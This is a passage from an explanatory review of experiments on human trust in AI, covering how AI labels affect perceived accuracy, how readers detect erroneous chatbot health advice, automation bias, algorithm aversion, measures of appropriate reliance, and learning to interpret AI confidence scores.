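Later experiments support a weaker version of the effect. Altay and Gilardi report that, in a study by Longoni and colleagues, calling human-written headlines AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when they saw both "AI" and "human" labels. Seeing both labels nearly doubled the penalty but was not necessary for it. The British readers of the article on basic income also penalised the label, though each saw only one article.

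In *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*, Cheng and Nam (2026) had 200 Americans rate how eerie they found an AI-generated picture of a woman modelling either a black dress or a black T-shirt. A caption described her as an AI-generated model or as a human one. The same pictures received an average eeriness score of 4.96 with the AI caption and 3.76 with the human caption. The difference was large for the dress (5.91 against 3.97) but not statistically significant for the T-shirt (4.01 against 3.54).

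Participants who saw the AI caption were also more anxious about buying the product, by 1.31 points. Cheng and Nam used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of that difference passed through eeriness:

1. The AI caption raised eeriness by 1.20 points.
2. Among people who saw the same caption, each extra point of eeriness went with 0.715 points more anxiety.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.86 points, or about two-thirds of the difference.

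The share was a little over half for worries about whether the product would perform well. This fits Schwarz's theory of feelings as information. The caption was about the model, but people seem to have treated the unease it caused as information about the dress.

The analysis cannot establish that order of events. Participants rated everything in one sitting, so someone may have called the model creepy because they were already worried about the dress. The ratings also overlapped heavily. Together with the caption, eeriness and the two kinds of worry accounted for 94% of the variation in whether people felt the product suited their self-image. Many participants may therefore have been expressing a single overall opinion. There was also no version without a caption, so "human model" may have reassured people as much as "AI-generated model" disturbed them.

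Some of the extra worry was reasonable. A photograph of a real woman in a dress shows how the fabric hangs, but an image generator may have invented the folds.

### Suspicion without a label

Readers of a labeled message know what to suspect, but most messages arrive without a label. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested how people respond to unlabeled messages, using AI-written personal messages such as an emailed apology. More than 1,300 Americans took part in the two experiments, according to Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*. The researchers told one group that a person had written the messages, another that AI had, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing.

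People who knew that AI had written a message described the sender with words such as "lazy" and "insincere". People who were told nothing about the author formed impressions just as positive as those formed by people who believed a person had written the message. Even people who used generative AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than others by default, although they judged the sender slightly less harshly when they knew AI had been used.

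These are averages over made-up situations, so they don't rule out that a few readers were suspicious, or that people are more suspicious in places where they expect AI (Molnar's example is universities). But AI had written every message, and the fourth group rated the senders no lower than the group that believed a person had written the messages. If AI-written messages reliably made people uneasy, the fourth group's ratings should have been lower.

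People may not remember which information came from AI. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content (such as ChatGPT) and three with human-written content (such as Wikipedia). They then took a surprise test on where they had seen each statement.

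Metzger and colleagues used participants' wrong answers to check whether they remembered the type of source after forgetting the specific site. Someone who has forgotten that a fact came from ChatGPT, but remembers that it came from an AI, will guess another AI site, such as Gemini, rather than Wikipedia. After allowing for lucky guesses, the researchers estimated that participants who had forgotten the site remembered that it was an AI site 0% of the time and that it was a human-written site 12% of the time. Participants recognised the statements well but hardly ever remembered the specific website, so they may have ignored sources altogether, rather than just the difference between AI and people.

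If this holds for everyday reading, people would often remember a claim made by AI but forget why they doubted it, even when the doubt was well founded.

Once people are thinking about AI, they can suspect it where there is none. Among Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants who saw only correct labels, 67.3% later said they had noticed unlabelled AI-generated images. There were none, so these people had either suspected human-made images or were simply agreeing with a leading question. But prompting does not always make people suspicious. Shen and colleagues' participants were asked about the origin of every post and still tended to call posts human-made.

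### When distrusting a label is reasonable

Distrusting content because it is labelled as AI-generated could be a sensible use of base rates. If AI content is false more often than other content, the label is evidence of error even for someone who can see nothing wrong with the text.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of falsehood with the label = odds without it × (share of false items with the label ÷ share of true items with the label)

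Suppose a headline looks 30% likely to be false, so the odds that it is false are 3 to 7. If false headlines are twice as likely as true ones to have an AI label, the odds for a labelled headline become 6 to 7, a probability of about 46%. The reader should distrust every labelled headline more, including the true ones. So rating true content lower when it has an AI label is not in itself a mistake.

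The experiments cannot easily rule this out. Researchers who balance truth across labelled and unlabelled items set the ratio in brackets to 1, so the label no longer helps predict error. Unless they tell participants this, people may reasonably apply what they have learned elsewhere. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. If most claims that people see beside realistic AI images are false, distrusting labelled claims would serve them better in daily life than it did in the experiment. But fact-checkers choose posts that look suspicious, so their selection is a poor guide to how often such claims are false in general.

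Some of the evidence fits the defence. People who reason from base rates should care how much of the work AI did, and Altay and Gilardi's participants cared about this. People who reason this way should also care less about the label when they have better evidence. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which people trusted AI-labelled news articles less, but the drop was much smaller when the researchers also listed the sources the AI had used.

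Base rates cannot explain the Chinese result, in which the label made false posts more credible and true posts less credible. If labelled posts are more likely to be false, a reader should trust them all less, whether they are true or false.

The defence works only if labelled content is false more often than unlabelled content of the same kind, in the place where the reader finds it. The label must also add information beyond what she can already see. If she already trusts an article less because it cites an invented book, she should not lower her trust again for an AI label that matters only because AI systems invent books. Finally, her distrust must be proportionate to the difference in error rates.

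Labelled content may be more accurate than unlabelled content even if AI makes more errors than people do, because labelling is often voluntary. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that most social media platforms rely on users to disclose realistic AI content. People who intend to deceive have good reason not to disclose it, and Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that they would seldom arouse suspicion.

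Suppose that honest users make 800 AI posts, of which 5% are false, and label 90% of them. Deceivers make 200 AI posts, of which 80% are false, and label 10% of them. There are also 1,000 human-made posts, of which 15% are false. (All these figures are invented, and true and false posts from the same group are equally likely to have labels.)

| Posts | Number | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
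| AI, labelled | 740 | 52 | 7% |
| AI, unlabelled | 260 | 148 | 57% |
| Human | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| All unlabelled posts | 1,260 | 298 | 24% |

AI posts are false 20% of the time and human posts 15%, so a reader is right to trust AI posts less on average. But if she relies on labels, she will distrust the posts labeled as AI, which are false 7% of the time, and trust the rest, which are false 24% of the time.

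Even where content labeled as AI is less accurate, the label can only help someone decide whether to use AI content at all, not which piece of it to believe.

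## Experiments with correct and incorrect AI answers

An AI label applies equally to right and wrong answers, but readers might still trust the wrong ones less. Most experiments on this question use health advice, and their results seem to conflict. In some, people trust bad advice almost as much as good advice, while in others they trust it far less.

### Two experiments on chatbot health advice

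For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. (The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high-accuracy if nobody chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". The other 44% counted as low-accuracy.

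Three online experiments followed, each with about 100 people. In one, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right 50% to 53% of the time. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
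| Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, a weak level of discrimination (d′ of about 0.5). It may be even weaker, because Shekar and colleagues report significant differences between high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers, but not between the two kinds of AI answer.

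However, the "low accuracy" group could include answers that no physician had called wrong, such as one rated accurate by one physician and "maybe" by three. The four physicians also knew that AI had written the answers, which seems to have affected their ratings. Three of them rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors', but six other physicians who rated both without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. The accuracy standard may therefore reflect some distrust of answers because AI wrote them, which an independent standard should exclude.

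The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, is full of typos and hard to follow. Participants generally found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's, so they may have trusted the AI's answers more partly because the prose was more fluent.

GPT-3 dates from 2020. Shekar and colleagues expect the same pattern with newer models because those models still invent facts, but their experiment cannot show whether the pattern has continued. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones could be easier or harder to notice.

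Denecke and Gabarron found a much larger difference in *But it sounded confident* (2026). In August 2025, 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, read ten accurate and five inaccurate chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. Participants rated their trust in the inaccurate replies about 2.0 points lower on a seven-point scale (b = −2.006), after adjustment for age, gender, previous chatbot use and self-rated health literacy.

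Participants disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of judgements of inaccurate replies and 14% of judgements of accurate ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.3, close to that of Reader A in the earlier example.

Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write both the accurate and the inaccurate replies, then classified them themselves against standard medical knowledge, without a clinician's review. That is a weaker check than using four physicians, but some of the errors were easy to identify without a physician. For example, the inaccurate heartburn reply told the user to "just ignore it" because heartburn "is never dangerous". Participants believed this reply the least of all, and 76.5% rejected it.

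The inaccurate headache reply was more plausible. It said the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water. Only 41.7% rejected it, and 35.7% thought it was accurate. If all five errors had been like this one, the average difference in trust would have been much smaller. The statistical model also treated the 15 replies as interchangeable, so its narrow 95% interval (1.88 to 2.14 points) understates how much the result could change with a different set of errors.

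### Confident tone and disclaimers

Eight of the 15 replies used confident wording and seven used tentative wording. Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded, again on a seven-point scale. The figures below are averages of the published ratings for each kind of reply.

| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.39 | 5.33 |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.01 | 4.10 |

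The wording barely changed how confident participants thought the chatbot sounded, but accuracy changed their ratings by more than a point. They rated "just ignore it" as less confident than hedged but sensible advice. They may have been expressing one overall opinion of each reply, as people seem to have done with skin lesion assessments and AI fashion models.

Tentative wording may still make errors harder to reject. Participants disagreed with the three confidently worded inaccurate replies 69% of the time, but with the two tentatively worded ones only 42% of the time. "It's probably just eye strain" is a weaker claim than "heartburn is never dangerous", so it is harder to call false. But the tentative errors were about chest pain and headaches, while the confident ones were about other problems, so the topics could equally explain the gap. Other aspects of tone, such as warmth or flattery,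 may have different effects.

Disclaimers had no consistent effect. About 88% of participants would have sought a second opinion after the inaccurate heartburn reply, which had a disclaimer, and about as many would have done so after the inaccurate rash and chest pain replies, which had none. Only 50% would have sought one after an accurate rash reply that had a disclaimer. Whether participants wanted a second opinion therefore seems to have depended more on the advice than on the disclaimer. However, the disclaimers varied in wording, and only one of the five inaccurate replies had one.

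Two other experiments on warnings reached opposite conclusions. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) reports that warnings failed in a randomised trial in which 186 fourth-year medical students evaluated three clinical cases. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students sorted pictures of tissue samples for signs of an invented disease, and a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they picked up. A warning can prompt people to look for an error, but they also need a way to find it. This may explain the difference, because anyone could check the tissue samples by seeing whether dark or light cells were more common.

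### Dependency on AI

In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o produce versions of five sets of hospital discharge instructions. Some versions preserved the medical content, while others contained deliberate changes to critical details, three per text in the first experiment and six in the second. Participants saw the original beside one AI version, so they could find the changes by comparing the two, even if they had no medical knowledge. Accuracy here means agreement with the original instructions.

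The first experiment involved 338 students, nearly all in business or economics, and the second involved 563 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first completed a questionnaire on their "learned dependency", meaning how habitually they relied on generative AI. In both experiments, people trusted accurate versions more than altered ones, but the difference was smaller among people who depended more on AI.

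The size of the difference in the first experiment is uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues report an effect of 2.107 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 2.88. That interval is surprisingly wide for an average difference among 338 people. Although the paper describes dependency scores as centred on their average, the interval looks more like that of a model with uncentred scores. In that case the formula would be:

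difference in trust = 2.107 − 0.399 × dependency score

Dependency scores ran from 1 to 5, so the predicted difference would be about 1.7 points for the least dependent person possible and 0.1 for the most dependent.

In the second experiment, the difference in trust between accurate and altered texts was only 0.203 points for someone of average dependency, and each extra point of dependency reduced it by 0.459. At that rate, someone about 0.44 points above average would trust both equally.

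Oddly, six errors produced a smaller difference than three. The trust scale may partly explain this, because two of the four statements in the second experiment were about AI in general ("I trust AI tools") rather than the text. The participants may also have read less carefully, because they received $0.50 for a task that had taken the students about ten minutes.

Careless reading could also produce the link with dependency. Someone who skims the texts and agrees with most statements will score high on both dependency and trust and respond little to errors. Few participants gave identical answers throughout, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues measured dependency but did not change it, so they cannot show that relying on AI makes people less sensitive to errors. People who are less sensitive to errors might instead come to rely on AI more.

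Highlighting key passages in bold did not restore the lost sensitivity, even in the second experiment, where the bold text covered all six altered places. Highlighting also had no reliable effect on trust overall, but useful highlighting should lower trust in altered texts and raise it in accurate ones, and those effects could cancel out in the average.

### Wrong answers with persuasive reasons

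A wrong answer can also come with an argument for it. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. All the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help, one saw correct AI explanations, and one saw misleading explanations that the researchers had designed to seem plausible, often by arguing from true premises to a false conclusion. The following figures are from *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial.

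| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Confidence (1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading option | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Students who saw misleading explanations chose the option the explanation promoted about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with no help. Their confidence rose as much as it did for students who saw correct explanations, though it should have fallen if the misleading explanations had made them uneasy. They were also about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, while students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right.

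These students had not begun their main clinical training. If each question had five options, as such questions often do, those with no help did little better than guessing, so they had almost no knowledge that a false explanation could contradict. It is harder to understand why the correct explanations hardly helped, since an explanation that can lead most students to a wrong option should be able to lead them to the right one. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed to an answer less clearly. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial on the trial by Ong, Sui and colleagues, suggests that ready-made answers can discourage active learning, but that does not explain why students who were given a correct explanation failed to pick the right option.

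*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reports that confidence and accuracy changed separately. Participants became more accurate, but no more confident, when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw its explanation, only their confidence increased.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how persuasive reasons affect people's responses to right and wrong advice in the same experiment. They showed 12 skin images to each of 623 people without medical backgrounds and asked whether each image showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The images had known diagnoses, and the AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by the model GPT-4V.

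With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With the written explanation, it rose by 13.4 and fell by 21.1. The explanation made people more willing to follow the AI in both cases, which is mainly a change in response bias. They still benefited overall, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7 points

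A person who can't tell when a mostly accurate AI is wrong can therefore still do better by following it than by deciding alone. This improvement in overall accuracy doesn't help a patient whose melanoma the AI misses.

In one example, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma and noted in its explanation that the two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign. A layperson could see from the picture that the observation was roughly true, but would not know how much weight to give it.

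### Errors that readers could have spotted anyway

These differences suggest that people distrust an error when they can see what is wrong, and otherwise treat the answer like any other. A simple model makes the idea precise. Suppose that readers notice the error in a proportion k of wrong answers and distrust all of those, but distrust the remaining wrong answers only as often as right ones. If f is the false-alarm rate, then:

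hit rate = k + (1 − k) × f

The value of k is about 8% for Shekar and colleagues' participants and about 51% for Denecke and Gabarron's. One rule can therefore account for both results if the errors in the later experiment were much easier to notice. But this calculation isn't evidence for the rule, because k is calculated from the same ratings it is supposed to explain. If "errors people can spot" just means "errors people distrusted", the rule is true by definition.

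*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers a better test because it measured how detectable errors were separately from how much people distrusted them. Participants read chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws, reported whether they had found an error, and rated their agreement and trust. Trust was lower where detection was higher (r = −0.45). Omissions were the hardest flaws to detect and did little to reduce agreement or trust. People who missed a flaw often reported high trust. Trust was also strongly correlated with agreement (r = 0.82), so some people may have looked for an error because they disliked the conclusion.

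Omissions matter for the insurance example. A reply that leaves out a cheaper policy contains nothing for the customer to find fault with.

Experiments have also tested whether knowledge protects people from wrong AI advice. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease themselves. The physicians benefited from AI help and its errors did not mislead them much, but their accuracy had little room to fall, since they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without AI. Medical students doing the same task deferred more to wrong advice, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, which used pictures of eardrums, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most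 experienced physicians.

Other results show that knowledge is not enough to protect people from AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had none. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, half of whom trusted false AI diagnoses.

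The hypothesis therefore slightly overstates how well distrust tracks error. These physicians were better placed than most people to spot the errors, and Ahmed and colleagues' participants had the original text beside the altered one, yet many of them trusted the errors. Distrust seems to follow the errors people notice, and they miss some that they could have noticed.

How much people notice about an answer depends on what they compare it with. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which people who saw explanations in isolation trusted genuine ones and ones that misrepresented the model's reasoning equally. People can also compare an AI's answer with their own first answer. Xu and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions did more damage, among both physicians and the public, when people saw them before making their own diagnosis.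 Feedback gives people another comparison. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learn the right answers over many trials come to rely somewhat more on a helpful AI than on an unhelpful one.

None of this rules out that people have a vague but useful sense of when an answer is wrong. To test for one, researchers would have to check whether people who can't say what is wrong with an answer still distrust wrong answers more than right ones.

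### Ratings of trust and feelings of unease

The main experiments on right and wrong answers measured people's considered judgements or actions rather than their feelings. Shekar and colleagues asked people how trustworthy an answer was. Denecke and Gabarron asked people whether advice was accurate and whether they would follow it. Ahmed and colleagues used statements such as "The GenAI's output is accurate". Teng and colleagues recorded people's answers and their confidence in them, as did Xu and colleagues.

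In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a qualitative study with 192 participants, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) identified intuition, along with expertise and experience, as a factor in how people detect false statements by AI. This is evidence about how people explain their successes, so it cannot show how often the same intuition misses an error or flags a true statement.

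Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a questionnaire with five statements about distrust. Four describe feeling uncomfortable, distressed, tense or uneasy about a particular piece of AI advice, and the fifth is that following the advice could pose health risks. Among 385 people in the United Kingdom, answers to the five statements correlated strongly with one another (0.64 to 0.81), so people who felt uneasy also tended to judge the advice risky.

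Each participant read about a patient, chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care, saw advice from OpenAI's o3 model, and chose again. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's recommendation, distrust was only weakly linked to whether they switched to it (r = −0.19), while trust was more strongly linked (r = 0.35).

Kopka and colleagues were validating the questionnaire and did not test whether unease differed between correct and incorrect advice, but other researchers could use the same statements to do so.

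## Experiments on repeated use of an imperfect system

Unlike someone who reads a single chatbot answer about heartburn, someone who uses the same system for weeks sees some of its mistakes and could learn from them how much to distrust it, and perhaps when. Experiments on repeated use test whether people do this. Most record people's decisions or general ratings of trust, so they are better evidence about reliance than about unease.

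### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* attributes this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

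In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported an apparently opposite finding, which they called algorithm appreciation. In numerical estimation tasks, people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. These participants had not first seen the algorithm fail, so both findings can be true. People may expect algorithms to be accurate and then react strongly when one is not. If so, algorithm aversion is an excessive response to real errors, because an algorithm that is wrong 20% of the time is still a better choice than a person who is wrong 30% of the time.

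Aversion also depends on things other than errors. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly, although being able to do so doesn't make the algorithm more accurate.

The timing of errors does not explain every difference between studies. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) summarises experiments in which reactions depended on whether the task seemed objective or subjective, and others in which people resisted medical AI because they thought it would neglect what was unique about them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, combines these ideas in one framework. People favoured AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment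 (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50).

Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, in countries with low unemployment, and in studies where different participants judged the AI and the human. It was stronger in what people said than in what they did. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

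A slightly later meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and finds a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). It describes this aversion as highly context-dependent, quick to change, and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

Neither meta-analysis can show whether people's preferences are correct. The framework's first condition is *perceived* capability, and people may be wrong about what a system can do.

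### Automation bias

People also accept wrong answers from AI systems. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. The important threshold was 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38.

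That gives an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 ÷ 560). The rate sounds low partly because the 560 include many assessments in which the AI could not have misled the expert, because either the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. When experts changed sides, more than half of the changes were for the worse. Time pressure left the rate at about 7% but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

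A run of good advice may make people more likely to accept bad advice later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review describes no version of the experiment without the initial run of correct suggestions, so it is unclear how much that run contributed to these drops.

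In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra work, and people with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. In *Examining Human Reliance on Artificial Intelligence in Decision Making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues gave 295 people guidance on whether faces were real or synthetic, and the guidance was right only half the time. People with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart when they believed the guidance came from AI. Attitudes towards AI made no such difference when people believed the guidance came from humans.

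Dislike of AI may offer some protection against bad advice, but people who dislike AI may also reject its good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people made each error in the same identification task. Members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, but they did not seem any readier to accept correct advice.

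### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Measuring it takes two numbers, which researchers can calculate if they record people's answers before and after the advice:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
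- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, calculated both for 223 dermatologists. Each doctor rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI's rating, and could then revise their own. The researchers made the AI wrong on five images and told the doctors that it was about 80% accurate. The doctors did not find out which advice had been right until the end.

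| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 | 82 |

Relative AI reliance was 139 ÷ 1,384, or 10.04%. Relative self-reliance was 487 ÷ 569, or 85.6%.

The second figure probably reflects doctors' general reluctance to change their minds more than good judgement about when to distrust the AI. They also stuck with a wrong answer in 90.0% of the cases where the AI was right, so they resisted good advice at least as often as bad advice. Treating resistance as distrust gives a d′ of about −0.2.

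That comparison is rough because Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong. If a lesion was malignant, a doctor who moved from 70 to 60 after bad advice counted as misled, but one who moved from 20 to 60 after good advice did not count as corrected. A finer measure, based on how far doctors moved their ratings, showed slightly larger shifts towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice (d = 0.1).

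Their caution still led to many errors. In the 1,953 cases in the table, doctors ended up right 626 times (32%), but they would have been right 1,384 times (71%) if they had always adopted the AI's answer. Across all the images, their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

A single trust score would hide this pattern, even though doctors with the same score could need opposite kinds of help. Suppose a hospital recorded only that doctors changed their answers in 221 of the 1,953 cases, or 11%. All 221 switches could have been to correct advice, giving an AI reliance of 16% and a self-reliance of 100%, or all could have been to incorrect advice, giving an AI reliance of zero and a self-reliance of 61%.

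A trust questionnaire has the same weakness. Doctors who trusted the system more had higher AI reliance but lower self-reliance, meaning they followed both its correct and incorrect advice more often. More experienced doctors trusted the system slightly less, and they were better at resisting its errors but worse at accepting its corrections.

Lower trust in wrong advice also does not guarantee that people reject it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

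### Seeing more errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people watch a system fail. Unlike the dermatologists, who had to take the AI's accuracy on faith, the 577 American adults in this study saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

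Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and participants paid that price only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth.

Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error in ten to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so people became only slightly less willing to use the tool as its error rate rose. For someone who expects the tool to keep failing at the same rate and has no other costs, the chance to use it is worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a fall of 20 cents compared with six cents in the bids.

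That does not make the participants irrational, because ten attempts are a small sample and anyone who already had a view of AI tools should have adjusted it only partway. Participants also had to write the prompts, so they may have worried about their own mistakes.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. People bid an average of $0.23 for the AI after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, but the difference was not significant. Easy failures did slightly lower people's stated general expectations of how useful AI would be to them.

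Average bids can't show whether participants learned which diagrams the tool got wrong. A participant who had learned this would bid high for the diagrams the tool could draw and almost nothing for the rest, but might have the same average bid as someone who had noticed only how many it got wrong.

### Learning to correct a misleading confidence score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn when to trust an AI's individual answers. In each of 50 rounds, 200 people briefly watched a cloud of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common along with its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned immediately whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

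The AI was right half the time, but its confidence scores differed between groups. The scores were a reasonable guide for one group, consistently too high or too low for two others, and reversed for the last, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Confidence score | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
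| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to tell the overconfident AI's wrong answers from its right ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious of it. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones (d′ of about 2.3).

Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people translate the AI's confidence score into their own estimate of its accuracy. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is a probability:

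log-odds of estimated accuracy = b + w × log-odds of reported confidence

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate for every answer, and w is how strongly the person responds to the score. If w is zero, the person ignores the score, and if w is negative, the person treats high confidence as a bad sign.

After each round, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the estimate. The difference is the prediction error, and the person then makes two adjustments:

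- b changes by a learning rate × the prediction error.
- w changes by a learning rate × the prediction error × the log-odds of the reported confidence.

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of how animals and people learn from surprise. Participants began with an estimated average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. When the AI reports 80% confidence, the log-odds of its score are 1.39, so a participant with these values estimates its accuracy at 83%. If the AI is then wrong, the prediction error is −0.83. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both numbers, b falls to 0.45 and w to 0.48. The next time the AI reports 80% confidence, the participant estimates its accuracy at 75%.

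In this model, a change in b alone makes a person more or less suspicious of every answer, much like a shift in response bias. A change in w makes suspicion depend more or less on the score, which is how a person comes to distrust some answers more than others. When fitted to the data, the model matched 75% of the decisions people made.

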